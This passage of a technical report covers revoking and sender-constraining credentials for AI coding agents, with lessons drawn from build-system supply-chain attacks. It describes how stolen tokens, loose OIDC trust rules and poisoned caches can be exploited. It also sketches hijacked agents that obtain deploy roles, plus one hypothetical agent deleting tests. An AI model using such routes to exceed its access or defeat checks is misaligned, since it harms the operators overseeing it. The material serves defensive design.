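3. It invalidates the token and returns a success code. It returns the same code if the token was already invalid.
4. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the program has to assume that the token still works, and try again later.

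A success code in response to a revocation request doesn't guarantee that other servers will refuse the token. Servers that use introspection detect the revocation at their next lookup, but those that only check signatures never do. The OAuth revocation standard requires support for revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also say that the standard is not generally meant as a defence against theft. Only the program that received a token can cancel it through the standard, so a security team that finds a token in a log file needs another method, such as an administrator's console.

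### How long a thief keeps access

Let *R* be the token's remaining lifetime when a thief steals it, *T* the time until the owner detects the theft and revokes the token, and *P* the time the revocation takes to reach every server that accepts the token. The thief then has access for

min(*R*, *T* + *P*).

The table assumes that the theft happens just after issue, so that *R* is the full lifetime, and that *P* is five minutes.

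| Owner detects the theft after | 15-minute token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 hours | 15 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Never | 15 minutes | 24 hours |

If the 15-minute token is stolen with ten minutes left, revocation shortens the thief's access by five minutes when the owner detects the theft after five minutes, and by nothing when detection takes ten minutes or more. For the 24-hour token, the benefit of revocation depends almost entirely on how quickly the owner detects the theft, and detection is often slow. Cloudflare heard about the theft of its Salesforce data six days after the thief had copied it.

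The formula covers only a single access token. Someone who steals a refresh token can use it to get new access tokens, so a company that relies on expiry for its access tokens still needs a way to revoke refresh tokens.

### Deleted keys that still work

Large cloud providers run many servers, and a deletion doesn't reach all of them at once. Leon measured the delay in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a study for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until Google had rejected every request for several minutes. The deleted keys worked for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16.

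One minute after a key's deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. A thief can keep trying until a request reaches a server that still accepts the key. Yet Google's console shows the owner a message that a deleted key can no longer make requests.

Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds and its newer keys for the Gemini models in about a minute, so the company's size doesn't make the older keys' delay unavoidable. Leon also cites research that found a four-second delay for deleted AWS keys. Google declined to change how the older keys behave and, as Leon understands it, regards their delay as a known property of the system.

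Expiry has almost no such delay, because each server can compare the token's expiry time with its own clock. If a broker issues a Google API key just in time for a five-minute task and then deletes it, the key may work for 28 minutes in all. A token that expires after ten minutes would be safer, even if nobody could revoke it.

### Sending cancellations to the servers

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) keeps signed tokens but has Entra ID notify other services when a user's account changes. Microsoft lists five events that trigger a notice:

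- someone deletes or disables the account
- the password changes
- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's software rates the user as high-risk

Suppose an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens. Entra ID sends the event to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. When the user's program next presents its access token, Exchange finds the event and refuses the token, even though it has a valid signature and hasn't expired. The program must return to Entra ID, which asks the user to log in again.

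Microsoft used CAE to justify longer token lifetimes. Without it, Entra ID normally rechecks the account only when a program renews its token, so a shorter lifetime means more frequent checks. Microsoft tried shortening lifetimes further, but found that this made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. With CAE, an event can cut off access at any time, so frequent renewal matters less. Microsoft announced early on that it was raising the lifetime of these tokens to 24 hours, and it can now reach 28, compared with a default of one hour for ordinary tokens. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without affecting security.

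The formula gives a reason to doubt the last part. A stolen 28-hour token is less dangerous than a stolen one-hour token only if the theft is detected and the revocation reaches the services in less than an hour. If nobody notices the theft, the thief gets 28 hours instead of one. CAE can still stop some undetected thieves if the company allows access only from certain network addresses, because the service itself can then refuse a token sent from anywhere else.

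Microsoft warns that other events may not take effect for up to 15 minutes. The delays in ERNW's tests were mostly shorter. SharePoint Online and Teams usually refused a token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange Online often took up to five minutes. Network address rules took effect immediately. According to Insinuator, ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

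CAE's limited coverage is a bigger weakness than its speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 supported CAE. Azure Storage, Azure Key Vault (which stores secrets) and Azure Resource Manager (which controls cloud resources) showed no sign of support, and a coding agent might well need all three. Programs also have to request a CAE token, and Microsoft's own programs often don't. Someone who steals a refresh token that isn't tied to a device can therefore request an ordinary access token, which CAE events don't cancel.

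Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues that Microsoft's programs should by now use CAE tokens where possible, and that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. The risk is limited in practice, since only 7 of the 33 services issued long-lived tokens in ERNW's tests. A company can also bring the lifetime back to between 60 and 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

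Other companies cannot connect their own services to Microsoft's system directly, but they can build something similar from open standards. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the Shared Signals Framework, which defines how systems send each other security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the events for login sessions. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users", so a company could use CAEP to tell several services at once that an agent's session is over.

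That requires every service to understand the message. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for messages about revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet company rules. The profile isn't final, and the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

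### How AWS cancels a session

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says nobody can revoke a temporary credential once AWS has issued it. But AWS checks the credential's permissions on every request, so an administrator can make it useless by denying all its permissions.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that revokes all of a role's existing temporary credentials. If an administrator presses it at 14:00:00, AWS adds a rule to the role that denies every action to credentials issued before about 14:00:30. The extra 30 seconds cover credentials issued while the rule is still spreading through AWS's systems. This method needs one timestamp per role and no list of cancelled tokens.

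But the rule cuts off everyone using the role, so in the earlier example every coding agent running under `bugfix-agent` would lose access because one misbehaved. All of them can get new credentials after 14:00:30, including the misbehaving agent, unless the administrator first blocks it at the broker. Some of the others may remain locked out, because AWS's command-line tool keeps using a stored credential until it expires or someone deletes it.

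AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that an administrator can cancel one session by writing a rule that denies everything to that session's label, which is another reason for a broker to give each task its own label. The rule has to be an explicit denial, because a bucket's own policy may still grant the agent access. AWS adds that policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect.

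### Tokens obtained with other tokens

Cancelling a credential doesn't always cancel the credentials obtained with it. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* reports that temporary AWS credentials keep working after the owner disables the long-lived key used to create them, and that intruders have exploited this. Security teams often disable only the key. CrowdStrike advises them to deny all permissions to the key's user, which also stops the temporary credentials.

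A similar gap appears when a program uses one AWS role to assume another. Blocking the first session may leave the second running, because the program can give the second a different label. AWS recommends setting a source identity, a name that the program can't change and that AWS carries into every later session, so that a single rule denying that name stops them all.

When an OAuth server revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke the access tokens issued under the same user approval, if it supports revoking access tokens. This helps less when one agent delegates to another. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no way to chain several. If a sub-agent exchanges its token for one from another company's server, that server may never be notified that the first token has been revoked.

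Macaroons are easier to cancel as a group because every narrowed copy contains the original identifier, so a service that rejects the identifier rejects all the copies. An issuer that can't track copies can at least make sure no new token expires later than the one it came from.

### The precedent of web certificates

Browsers have faced the same choice with the certificates that identify websites. A certificate might last for years, so a browser could ask the authority that issued it whether it was still valid. When the authority's server didn't answer, browsers usually accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing it would have made working websites unreachable. But an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic to impersonate a website can often block this check too, and the browser would then usually accept a revoked certificate.

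Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, proposed dropping revocation checks and issuing certificates that last only a few days. Browsers already cached revocation responses for days, so a certificate with a similar lifetime would give comparable protection.

The precedent also supports expiry for tokens, but less strongly. A company that runs its own log service can set it to refuse every request when the authorization server is down, whereas a browser maker could hardly impose such a rule on the whole web. A thief with a stolen token also usually has no control over the connection between the log service and the authorization server. The company still has to choose to refuse requests and accept that an outage at the authorization server will stop its agents.

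### Expiry alone, or both

Unlike revocation, expiry stops a stolen token from working even when nobody notices the theft. It also works when the authorization server is down, and it needs no list of revoked tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe short-lived access tokens, renewed with refresh tokens, as an alternative to revoking access tokens. For a 15-minute token that can only read crash logs, revocation might end its use a few minutes sooner, which is rarely worth a lookup on every request.

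The case for revocation is stronger when the agent itself is the problem, because someone may notice within seconds. A monitor might see the coding agent deleting tests, and an agent can make hundreds of requests in 15 minutes. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to intervene while an agent's work is still running. If the operator controls the machine, stopping the agent's process is usually the quickest way to do so, but it doesn't invalidate a token the agent has already passed to a sub-agent elsewhere.

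Operators also can't always choose a short enough lifetime. Credentials for AWS roles last at least 15 minutes and GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, however short the task. The case for revocation therefore depends on what the token allows as well as how long it lasts. A company could let agents read logs with signed tokens that it can't revoke, but require a check that the token is still valid before any agent deletes a database.

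## Can a stolen token be made useless to the thief?

A stolen bearer token works until it expires or its owner cancels it, but a sender-constrained token is useless to a thief who lacks its holder's private key. The program that requests the token creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The issuer ties the token to the public key, and the program then signs its requests with the private key, a method called proof of possession. The private key isn't sent with the requests, so someone who copies the token on its way to a server can't use it.

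### One request with DPoP

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of proof of possession for OAuth tokens. Suppose the coding agent needs Monday's crash reports from its company's log service.

1. The host program requests an access token and attaches a proof, a small JWT signed with its private key.
2. The authorization server checks the signature and writes a fingerprint (a hash) of the public key into the access token. If the token is opaque, the log service receives the fingerprint when it looks the token up.
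3. The host program sends the token to the log service with a new proof, signed for this request only.

The third step looks like this, with capitals in place of the long strings:

```http
GET /crashes/monday HTTP/1.1
Host: logs.example.com
Authorization: DPoP ACCESS_TOKEN
DPoP: SIGNED_PROOF
```

The decoded proof has a header containing the public key, followed by the signed details of the request:

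```json
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": "PUBLIC_KEY"
}
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://logs.example.com/crashes/monday",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "jti": "3f2b8c1e-5a47-4d09-9c6e-7b1f0a2d8e34",
  "ath": "HASH_OF_ACCESS_TOKEN",
  "nonce": "VALUE_FROM_LOG_SERVICE"
}
```

The log service checks the signature with the public key in the proof, then checks that this key matches the fingerprint in the token. The fields prevent different kinds of reuse:

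| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint in the token | Hash of the public key | Using the token with a proof signed by the thief's own key |
| `htm` | Request method | Using a proof for reading a file to delete the same file |
| `htu` | Address | Using the proof at another server, or for another file |
| `iat` | Time of signing | Using the proof much later |
| `jti` | Unique identifier | Using the proof twice within the permitted time |
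| `ath` | Hash of the access token | Using the proof with another token tied to the same key |
| `nonce` | Unpredictable value from the server | Using a proof that someone signed in advance |

To check `jti`, the service has to remember each identifier until its proof is too old to use. Fett and colleagues accept that this isn't always feasible, for example when several servers use the same address but don't share memory. If such a service accepts each proof for a minute, someone who captures a token and its proof can repeat that request for up to a minute.

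The nonce is optional and adds an extra exchange at the start. The log service rejects the first request and returns a nonce, and the host program signs a new proof that includes it. After that, the service can send new nonces with its normal responses.

A proof doesn't cover the request's body, most of its headers, or the query (the part of an address after a question mark). This makes `htm` and `htu` less useful for agents that connect to tools through MCP. An MCP client sends every tool call for a server to the same address with the same method, and names the tool in the body. A proof for a call that reads a file would therefore also be valid for a call that deletes one. To exploit this, an attacker would need to control a point where the traffic is unencrypted, such as a gateway, and use the proof either before the real request arrives or at a server that doesn't check `jti`.

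Companies can introduce DPoP gradually. A server that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a sender-constrained token as an ordinary bearer token, so programs keep working, but without the protection. A server that supports both bearer and sender-constrained tokens must refuse a sender-constrained token that arrives without a proof, because otherwise a thief could use a stolen one by leaving the proof out.

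An authorization server can also issue ordinary access tokens and bind only the refresh token to the key. This works for programs that have no client credentials, such as a coding assistant on a laptop. A thief who copied both tokens would lose access when the access token expired. This takes little work, because the services that the agent uses would not have to change.

### Mutual TLS, message signatures and workload proof tokens

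In TLS, the encryption protocol used by HTTPS, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) explains how to tie a token to the client's certificate. The authorization server writes a hash of the certificate into the token, and the log service compares it with the certificate on the connection. The client proves that it holds the private key when the connection opens, so requests need no separate proof. TLS also protects the whole request in transit, including the body.

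Mutual TLS suits an agent on a company's own servers, especially if SPIRE already gives it a certificate. The hash in the token matches only one certificate, so if SPIRE replaces that certificate after an hour, the program needs a new token even if the old one hasn't expired. The service must also request the client's certificate before it sees the token, so it often needs a separate address for these connections. If a load balancer in front of the service ends the TLS connection, the service has to rely on it to pass on the certificate information correctly. Client certificates are also awkward for people using browsers, which is one reason Fett and colleagues offer DPoP as an alternative.

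HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 IETF standard, lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. These can include the headers and a hash of the body, so a gateway can't turn a request to read a file into a request to delete it. This suits an agent whose requests can do serious damage and pass through other companies' systems. Both sides have to agree on what to sign, and a proxy that rewrites a signed header invalidates the signature, even if it has a legitimate reason to rewrite it.

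An IETF working group is also writing standards for programs that call each other. Its *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines an identity token for application protocols and an identity certificate for transport protocols such as TLS. The identity token names a program and its public key. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) defines the accompanying proof. The sample proof contains the recipient's address, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. The proof can also cover a separate token that describes the user and the task, so the recipient can consider both who is calling and on whose behalf.

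This design suits an agent that calls another agent or an internal tool. Campbell and Schwenkschuster forbid the recipient from relying on a bearer token in the same request to decide what the caller may do, because the request would then be only as secure as that token. They also warn that the proof leaves major portions of a request unprotected, so a malicious gateway could change them. The specification for the proof token was still a draft in August 2026.

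An earlier IETF standard, Token Binding, tied tokens to a key that the client used within its TLS connection. It required browsers, TLS software and servers to change together, and too few developers made the changes. Google removed experimental support for Token Binding from Chrome in 2018, the year the IETF published the standard. DPoP avoids this problem by putting the proof in an ordinary HTTP header, which an application can create without involving the browser's TLS software.

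### Where the thief gets the token

Servers sometimes write access tokens into their logs by accident. A sender-constrained token from a log is useless without the private key. If the log also contains the proof, the proof has usually expired by the time anyone reads the log. Campbell and Schwenkschuster still tell developers not to log proofs, because a server with weak replay checks might accept a recent one.

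If an attacker controls one of the agent's tools and the agent sends it a bearer token, the attacker can try that token at the company's other services. With DPoP, the attacker's server receives both the token and a valid proof, but the proof contains that server's address, so other services reject it. A company could get the same protection by issuing tokens that each work at only one service, but Fett and colleagues say many organisations have found this too cumbersome. Neither method protects data on the compromised server itself, which the attacker can read without a token.

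Whether a thief can use tokens copied from a token store depends on where the private keys are kept. In the Salesloft Drift breach, the thief would probably also have taken any private keys stored beside the tokens. Keeping the keys in a hardware security module, which signs on request but doesn't release them, would have made the copied access tokens useless elsewhere.

DPoP doesn't bind the refresh tokens of a service that has its own client credentials, because OAuth already requires the service to present those credentials when it renews a token. If the service keeps its client secret beside the refresh tokens, a thief can copy both.

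Signing requests protects a secret key only if the key is also stored safely. Programs sign AWS requests with a secret key instead of sending it, so someone who records a request doesn't learn the key. But attackers could still use the honeypot AWS keys on GitHub, and did so within minutes, because the leaked files contained the secret keys themselves.

### Code running beside the agent

Malicious code on the agent's machine may be able to read the private key from a file or memory, which would let the thief use the token from anywhere. If the key is stored in hardware that prevents its export, the thief can still use the hardware to sign proofs while the machine is online. According to Fett and colleagues, the thief can also send those proofs from another computer.

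The thief can also sign proofs in advance to use after the machine goes offline. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a work computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. An attacker on the coding agent's machine could sign thousands of proofs, dated throughout the next hour, and take them away with the access token. A server that requires fresh nonces would reject them.

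Without nonces, a thief can use prepared proofs with a stolen access token until the token expires. Each proof contains a hash of one access token, so nobody can sign it before that token exists. The thief could use a stolen refresh token and a prepared proof to get a new access token, but would have no proofs that work with it. Fett and colleagues therefore advise against long-lived access tokens on servers that don't use nonces.

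A thief may also be able to get new tokens tied to their own key. Fett and colleagues describe this attack on browser applications that can renew their access without asking the user. The same risk probably applies to unattended agents, which need to get tokens while no user is present. The authorization server can prevent this by accepting only a key it already associates with the agent, provided the thief can't use that key too.

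*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping private keys in a wallet, a separate process that signs requests according to fixed rules. The language model never sees the keys, so planted instructions can't make it reveal them. The wallet gives the same message for every refusal, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out the rules by trial and error.

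A hijacked agent can still request signatures from the wallet, and the wallet will sign anything its rules allow, including a change that plants a flaw in `billing`. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that a wallet reduces the risk of theft but does not eliminate it.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested their broker, which tied each token to the workload identity of the agent that received it. The broker rejected a stolen token when the attacker presented it under another identity, but accepted it when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The researchers had assumed from the start that attackers couldn't do this, so they describe the result as confirming an assumption, not as a flaw.

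The test doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal a real workload identity, which depends on the set-up. For example, if SPIRE recognises a coding agent only by its user account, any command run under that account can request the agent's identity. An attacker who gets the agent to run a command could then request the identity too, without having to steal it.

### Who accepts sender-constrained tokens?

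The Model Context Protocol (MCP) didn't require them as of December 2026. *Authorization* (2026), part of MCP's July 2026 specification, makes authorization optional, and clients that follow it must send access tokens in the bearer format. Each token is valid at only one server, but anyone who finds it in that server's log can use it there until it expires.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires secure token storage and recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from theft. When a program without client credentials uses a refresh token, the authorization server must also replace that token.

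DPoP may come to MCP later. The project had a DPoP proposal under review in March, according to a blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026). In November, a roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) still listed finalising DPoP as a goal, and its working group was still forming. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, with a freeze two and a half months earlier, so the proposal would have to be final by about mid-January to be included. According to the roadmap, existing MCP servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. DPoP can't protect a pasted API key, because the key has no associated key pair.

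Developers who want DPoP sooner can use add-ons, such as a package from the login software vendor Frontegg that adds DPoP proofs to an MCP client's requests. However, DPoP depends on HTTP headers, and many local MCP servers communicate with the client without HTTP. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes combining the token and its proof in one signed envelope, which could also work outside HTTP. It is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard.

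Support elsewhere is uneven. The social network Bluesky requires DPoP, while FAPI 2.0, a security profile for banking and other sensitive APIs, accepts either DPoP or mutual TLS. The login providers Auth0 and Okta support DPoP alongside bearer tokens, according to *DPoP*, an entry in the online glossary Semicolony, but that support is weak evidence of how many of their customers use it.

The coding agent gains little from this so far, because GitHub's installation tokens are bearer tokens. The agent's company can still put a broker in front of GitHub that accepts only sender-constrained tokens from agents. The broker keeps GitHub's token and makes the requests itself, so a thief who copies the agent's token can't use it with the broker or GitHub.

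Agents that operate a web browser usually depend on session cookies, which websites set after a user logs in and which work like bearer tokens. Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials for Chrome in 2024 and began testing them with business customers on Windows in 2025. The browser creates a private key, in the computer's TPM where possible, and the website issues cookies that last only a few minutes. To renew a cookie, the browser must sign a challenge with the key. Ordinary requests don't need a signature, so a thief can use a copied cookie until it expires. Each website has to add support, and an agent's browser on a cloud server may have no TPM to hold the key.

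## What do build systems teach about credentials for coding agents?

Tying a token to a private key gives little protection against malicious code that runs beside an agent, and coding agents routinely run other people's code. Automated build services have had the same problem for longer. A build service tests, packages and often publishes a project whenever someone changes its code. It downloads and runs hundreds of outside packages, sometimes on the same machine that holds the keys for releasing the product. Projects used to store long-lived keys with the service, but many have replaced them with credentials that last for one job.

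### A token for each job

In GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, a workflow file describes an automated process as one or more jobs, each of which runs on a machine called a runner. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a job token named `GITHUB_TOKEN`. It is an installation access token, the type that the broker requests for the coding agent, and it covers only the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's runners and 24 hours on a customer's.

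The workflow file sets the job's permissions:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  id-token: write
```

The `contents` line lets the job read the code but not change it. The `id-token` line lets the job request a signed statement of its identity from GitHub. Despite the word "write", it doesn't let the job change anything in the repository. GitHub advises giving the job token only the access the job needs.

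If a GitHub Actions job uses its token to push a change, the workflows that normally run after a push don't start. GitHub designed this to prevent endless loops, but it also stops an intruder with the token from starting a more privileged job by pushing a change. A job with the right permission can still start other workflows explicitly.

### Exchanging an identity statement for a credential

The job token works only on GitHub, so a job that deploys software to AWS needs another credential. The job can get one without a stored key by using federation through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard format for signed identity statements.

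1. An administrator configures AWS to accept statements signed by GitHub, and writes a trust rule that says which jobs may use a role named `deploy-billing`.
2. When the job runs, it requests an identity statement. GitHub signs a JWT that describes the job's repository, branch and workflow.
3. The job sends the statement to AWS and asks for the role.
4. AWS checks the signature with GitHub's public key, confirms that the statement is meant for AWS and hasn't expired, and compares its contents with the trust rule.
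5. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role, by default for an hour.

The statement's contents, called claims, might include these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-co/billing:environment:production",
  "repository": "example-co/billing",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "workflow": "Deploy"
}
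```

`iss` is the issuer and `aud` the intended recipient. `sub`, the subject, is the claim that trust rules most often check. Here it names the repository and an environment, a label under which GitHub can apply extra restrictions to a job. A safe rule requires an exact match:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-co/billing:environment:production"
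}
```

This rule is safe only if the owners have restricted the `production` environment to the `main` branch, where changes need review. Otherwise, anyone who can create a branch could add a workflow to it that uses the environment. The next rule is too loose even with that restriction:

```json
"StringLike": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-co/*"
}
```

The asterisk matches anything, so a job on any branch of any of the company's repositories can deploy the billing software. A rule that doesn't check `sub` is worse, because it accepts jobs from any GitHub user's repository. AWS no longer lets users save such a rule for GitHub.

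### Trusted publishing on PyPI and npm

Public package registries use the same exchange, which they call trusted publishing. A package's owner registers a repository and workflow with the registry. When that workflow runs, it presents its identity statement, and the registry returns a publishing credential that Datadog Security Labs describes as short-lived and tightly scoped. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, with upload tokens that last 15 minutes. Tens of thousands of projects had adopted it by the end of 2025. npm introduced its own version in July 2025.

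npm, which GitHub owns, then began to restrict long-lived tokens. Tokens that could change packages previously had no maximum lifetime. From October 2025, new ones lasted seven days by default and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) extended the 90-day limit to existing tokens of the newer, "granular" type. npm revoked the older "classic" tokens on 9 December, as GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) explains, and a developer who logs in by hand now gets a two-hour session.

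Some granular npm tokens skip two-factor authentication (2FA), the second step of a login, so that a job can publish unattended. A thief with one could create new tokens or add another maintainer. GitHub blocked both actions for these tokens in July 2026 (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026), and npm aims to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027.

Karlo Zanki, a researcher at ReversingLabs, says shorter credential lifetimes would not have stopped Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that published new infected packages as soon as it reached a maintainer's credentials.

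Projects that adopted trusted publishing often kept an old token as well, partly because the new system didn't cover everything they did. Until September 2026, a package could have only one trusted workflow, so some maintainers kept a long-lived token for their other releases, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Others needed a token to move labels such as `latest`, which determines the version people install by default. GitHub removed that need at the end of September, according to its *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026).

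An attacker used such a leftover token in 2026 to publish malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. VentureBeat reports that the project had set up trusted publishing, but npm still accepted the old token, and nothing forced the owners to delete it. The developer blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that trusted publishing wouldn't have solved the problem, because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's logged-in session and could have started a genuine release. That is probably right about this attacker, but the old token made the attack easier because it allowed the attacker to publish without putting anything in the project's repository.

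### Trust rules that accept too much

Trust rules don't expire when the tokens do, so a mistake in a rule can let an attacker keep requesting new tokens. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes one such mistake on npm, which identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. If the owner renamed or deleted their account, a stranger could register the old name, create a repository with the same address and publish the package. The security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed this way, with over 10 million downloads between them.

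GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. A new trust rule also now expires unless someone publishes successfully with it within 48 hours (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) links this limit to reclaimed repository names. Bloom's figure counts only packages vulnerable to this one mistake, so it doesn't show what share of all trust rules is too loose.

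On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42. They had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how they used the account to push a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches. npm's publishing rule specified the workflow's filename but not its branch, so npm accepted the counterfeit. Red Hat's protections for the `main` branch didn't stop the attackers because they never touched that branch.

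The malicious packages also carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record correctly named the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. An npm rule can also require an environment, and requiring one restricted to `main` would probably have stopped this attack.

npm accepts a job that matches any of a package's rules, so adding a stricter rule doesn't help unless the owner deletes the loose one.

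### When the attacker's code is inside the job

In March 2025, an attacker pointed the version labels of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a build component used by about 23,000 repositories, to malicious code. The code copied secrets from the build runner's memory and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Investigators found exposed secrets in the logs of 218 repositories. Most were job tokens, which expire when the job ends, so they were useless to anyone who read the log afterwards. Short lifetimes worked well here only because the attacker's code printed the secrets in a log instead of using them itself.

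The attack on TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, shows what happens when the code does use them. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence of events on 11 May 2026:

1. An outsider proposed a change. A workflow that measured the size of the software automatically built the proposed code, in a mode meant only for trusted code.
2. The code put malicious files in the build cache, a store of downloaded packages that the repository's jobs share to save time.
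3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job loaded the files from the cache and ran them.
4. The malicious code took the release job's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in two batches, about six minutes apart. The release job's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. TanStack had no long-lived npm token in the job to steal, and a token that lasted one minute would probably have been enough for the attack. The malicious packages then searched the machines of people who installed them for cloud keys and other credentials. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the harm was limited to the company's GitHub environment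 and did not reach customers' systems.

Several safeguards failed. A workflow ran a stranger's code with too much trust, and a less trusted job could write to a cache that a more trusted job later read. The workflow's author had tried to make the less trusted job read-only, but the `permissions` setting limits only the job token, and GitHub's software writes to the cache with a different credential. TanStack also notes that trusted publishing doesn't review individual releases, so any code that runs in the workflow can publish. Some developers quoted by InfoQ (2026) call trusted publishing a double-edged sword because a compromised workflow can create publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository.

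Attackers don't have to run code inside the release job if they can change what it releases. Microsoft (2026) reported that in July 2026 an attacker stole a privileged token from a vulnerable workflow of AsyncAPI, a set of open-source tools for programmers, and used it to insert malicious code into the project. AsyncAPI's genuine release workflow then published the code with valid provenance. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another malicious npm package with valid provenance.

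### Letting a job propose but not publish

npm's main answer is staged publishing, which it introduced in May 2026. A job uploads a new version, and a maintainer approves it with 2FA before anyone can install it. GitHub (2026) says this cuts the link between a compromised build and the distribution of malware, and it recommends that trusted workflows be allowed only to stage. TanStack's attacker could then have uploaded the 84 versions, but a maintainer would have had to approve them. The protection depends on that person noticing something wrong, which is difficult when the malicious code is hidden in a routine release. npm does at least keep the approval button disabled until its malware scan has finished.

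Projects that can't yet use trusted publishing can create tokens that only stage new versions. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still move labels such as `latest`. Someone who stole a token couldn't use it to release new code, but could make an old version with a known flaw the default.

GitHub has also closed the routes that TanStack's attacker used to get into the release job. Since June 2026, its standard component for fetching code no longer fetches an outsider's code by default in the riskiest modes, and jobs that untrusted people can trigger can read the shared cache but not write to it.

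### How coding agents get access to a repository

The best-known coding agents already follow much of this design. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for example, runs in a GitHub Actions job on a temporary machine. It can push changes to only one branch of the repository where someone assigned it the task, and a person has to review and merge them. By default, GitHub also requires a person's approval before running the project's workflows on the agent's changes. Otherwise, the agent could write code that a more privileged job would run, as TanStack's attacker did.

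Anthropic's Claude Code can run inside a customer's GitHub Actions job, usually when someone mentions it in a comment. The job requests an identity statement from GitHub and sends it to Anthropic, which returns a short-lived installation token for that repository. The hosted version of Claude Code keeps GitHub's token away from the agent. A proxy outside the agent's machine checks each request, allows pushes only to the working branch, and adds the token.

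OpenAI's hosted Codex also uses short-lived installation tokens from a GitHub App. If a developer supplies other secrets, for example to download private packages, Codex gives them to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. A hijacked agent therefore can't read them unless a setup script left a copy.

These arrangements can conflict with trust rules a company wrote before it had agents. To get its GitHub token, the Claude Code job needs `id-token: write`, which also lets the job request identity statements for other services. A job triggered by a comment runs on the repository's default branch, so its `sub` claim is normally `repo:example-co/billing:ref:refs/heads/main`. A deployment job on `main` that uses no environment has the same claim. If AWS accepts that claim for the `deploy-billing` role, a hijacked agent that can run commands in its job can also obtain the role.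 The rule that requires the `production` environment would prevent this, as long as the agent's workflow cannot use that environment.

### Where the comparison breaks down

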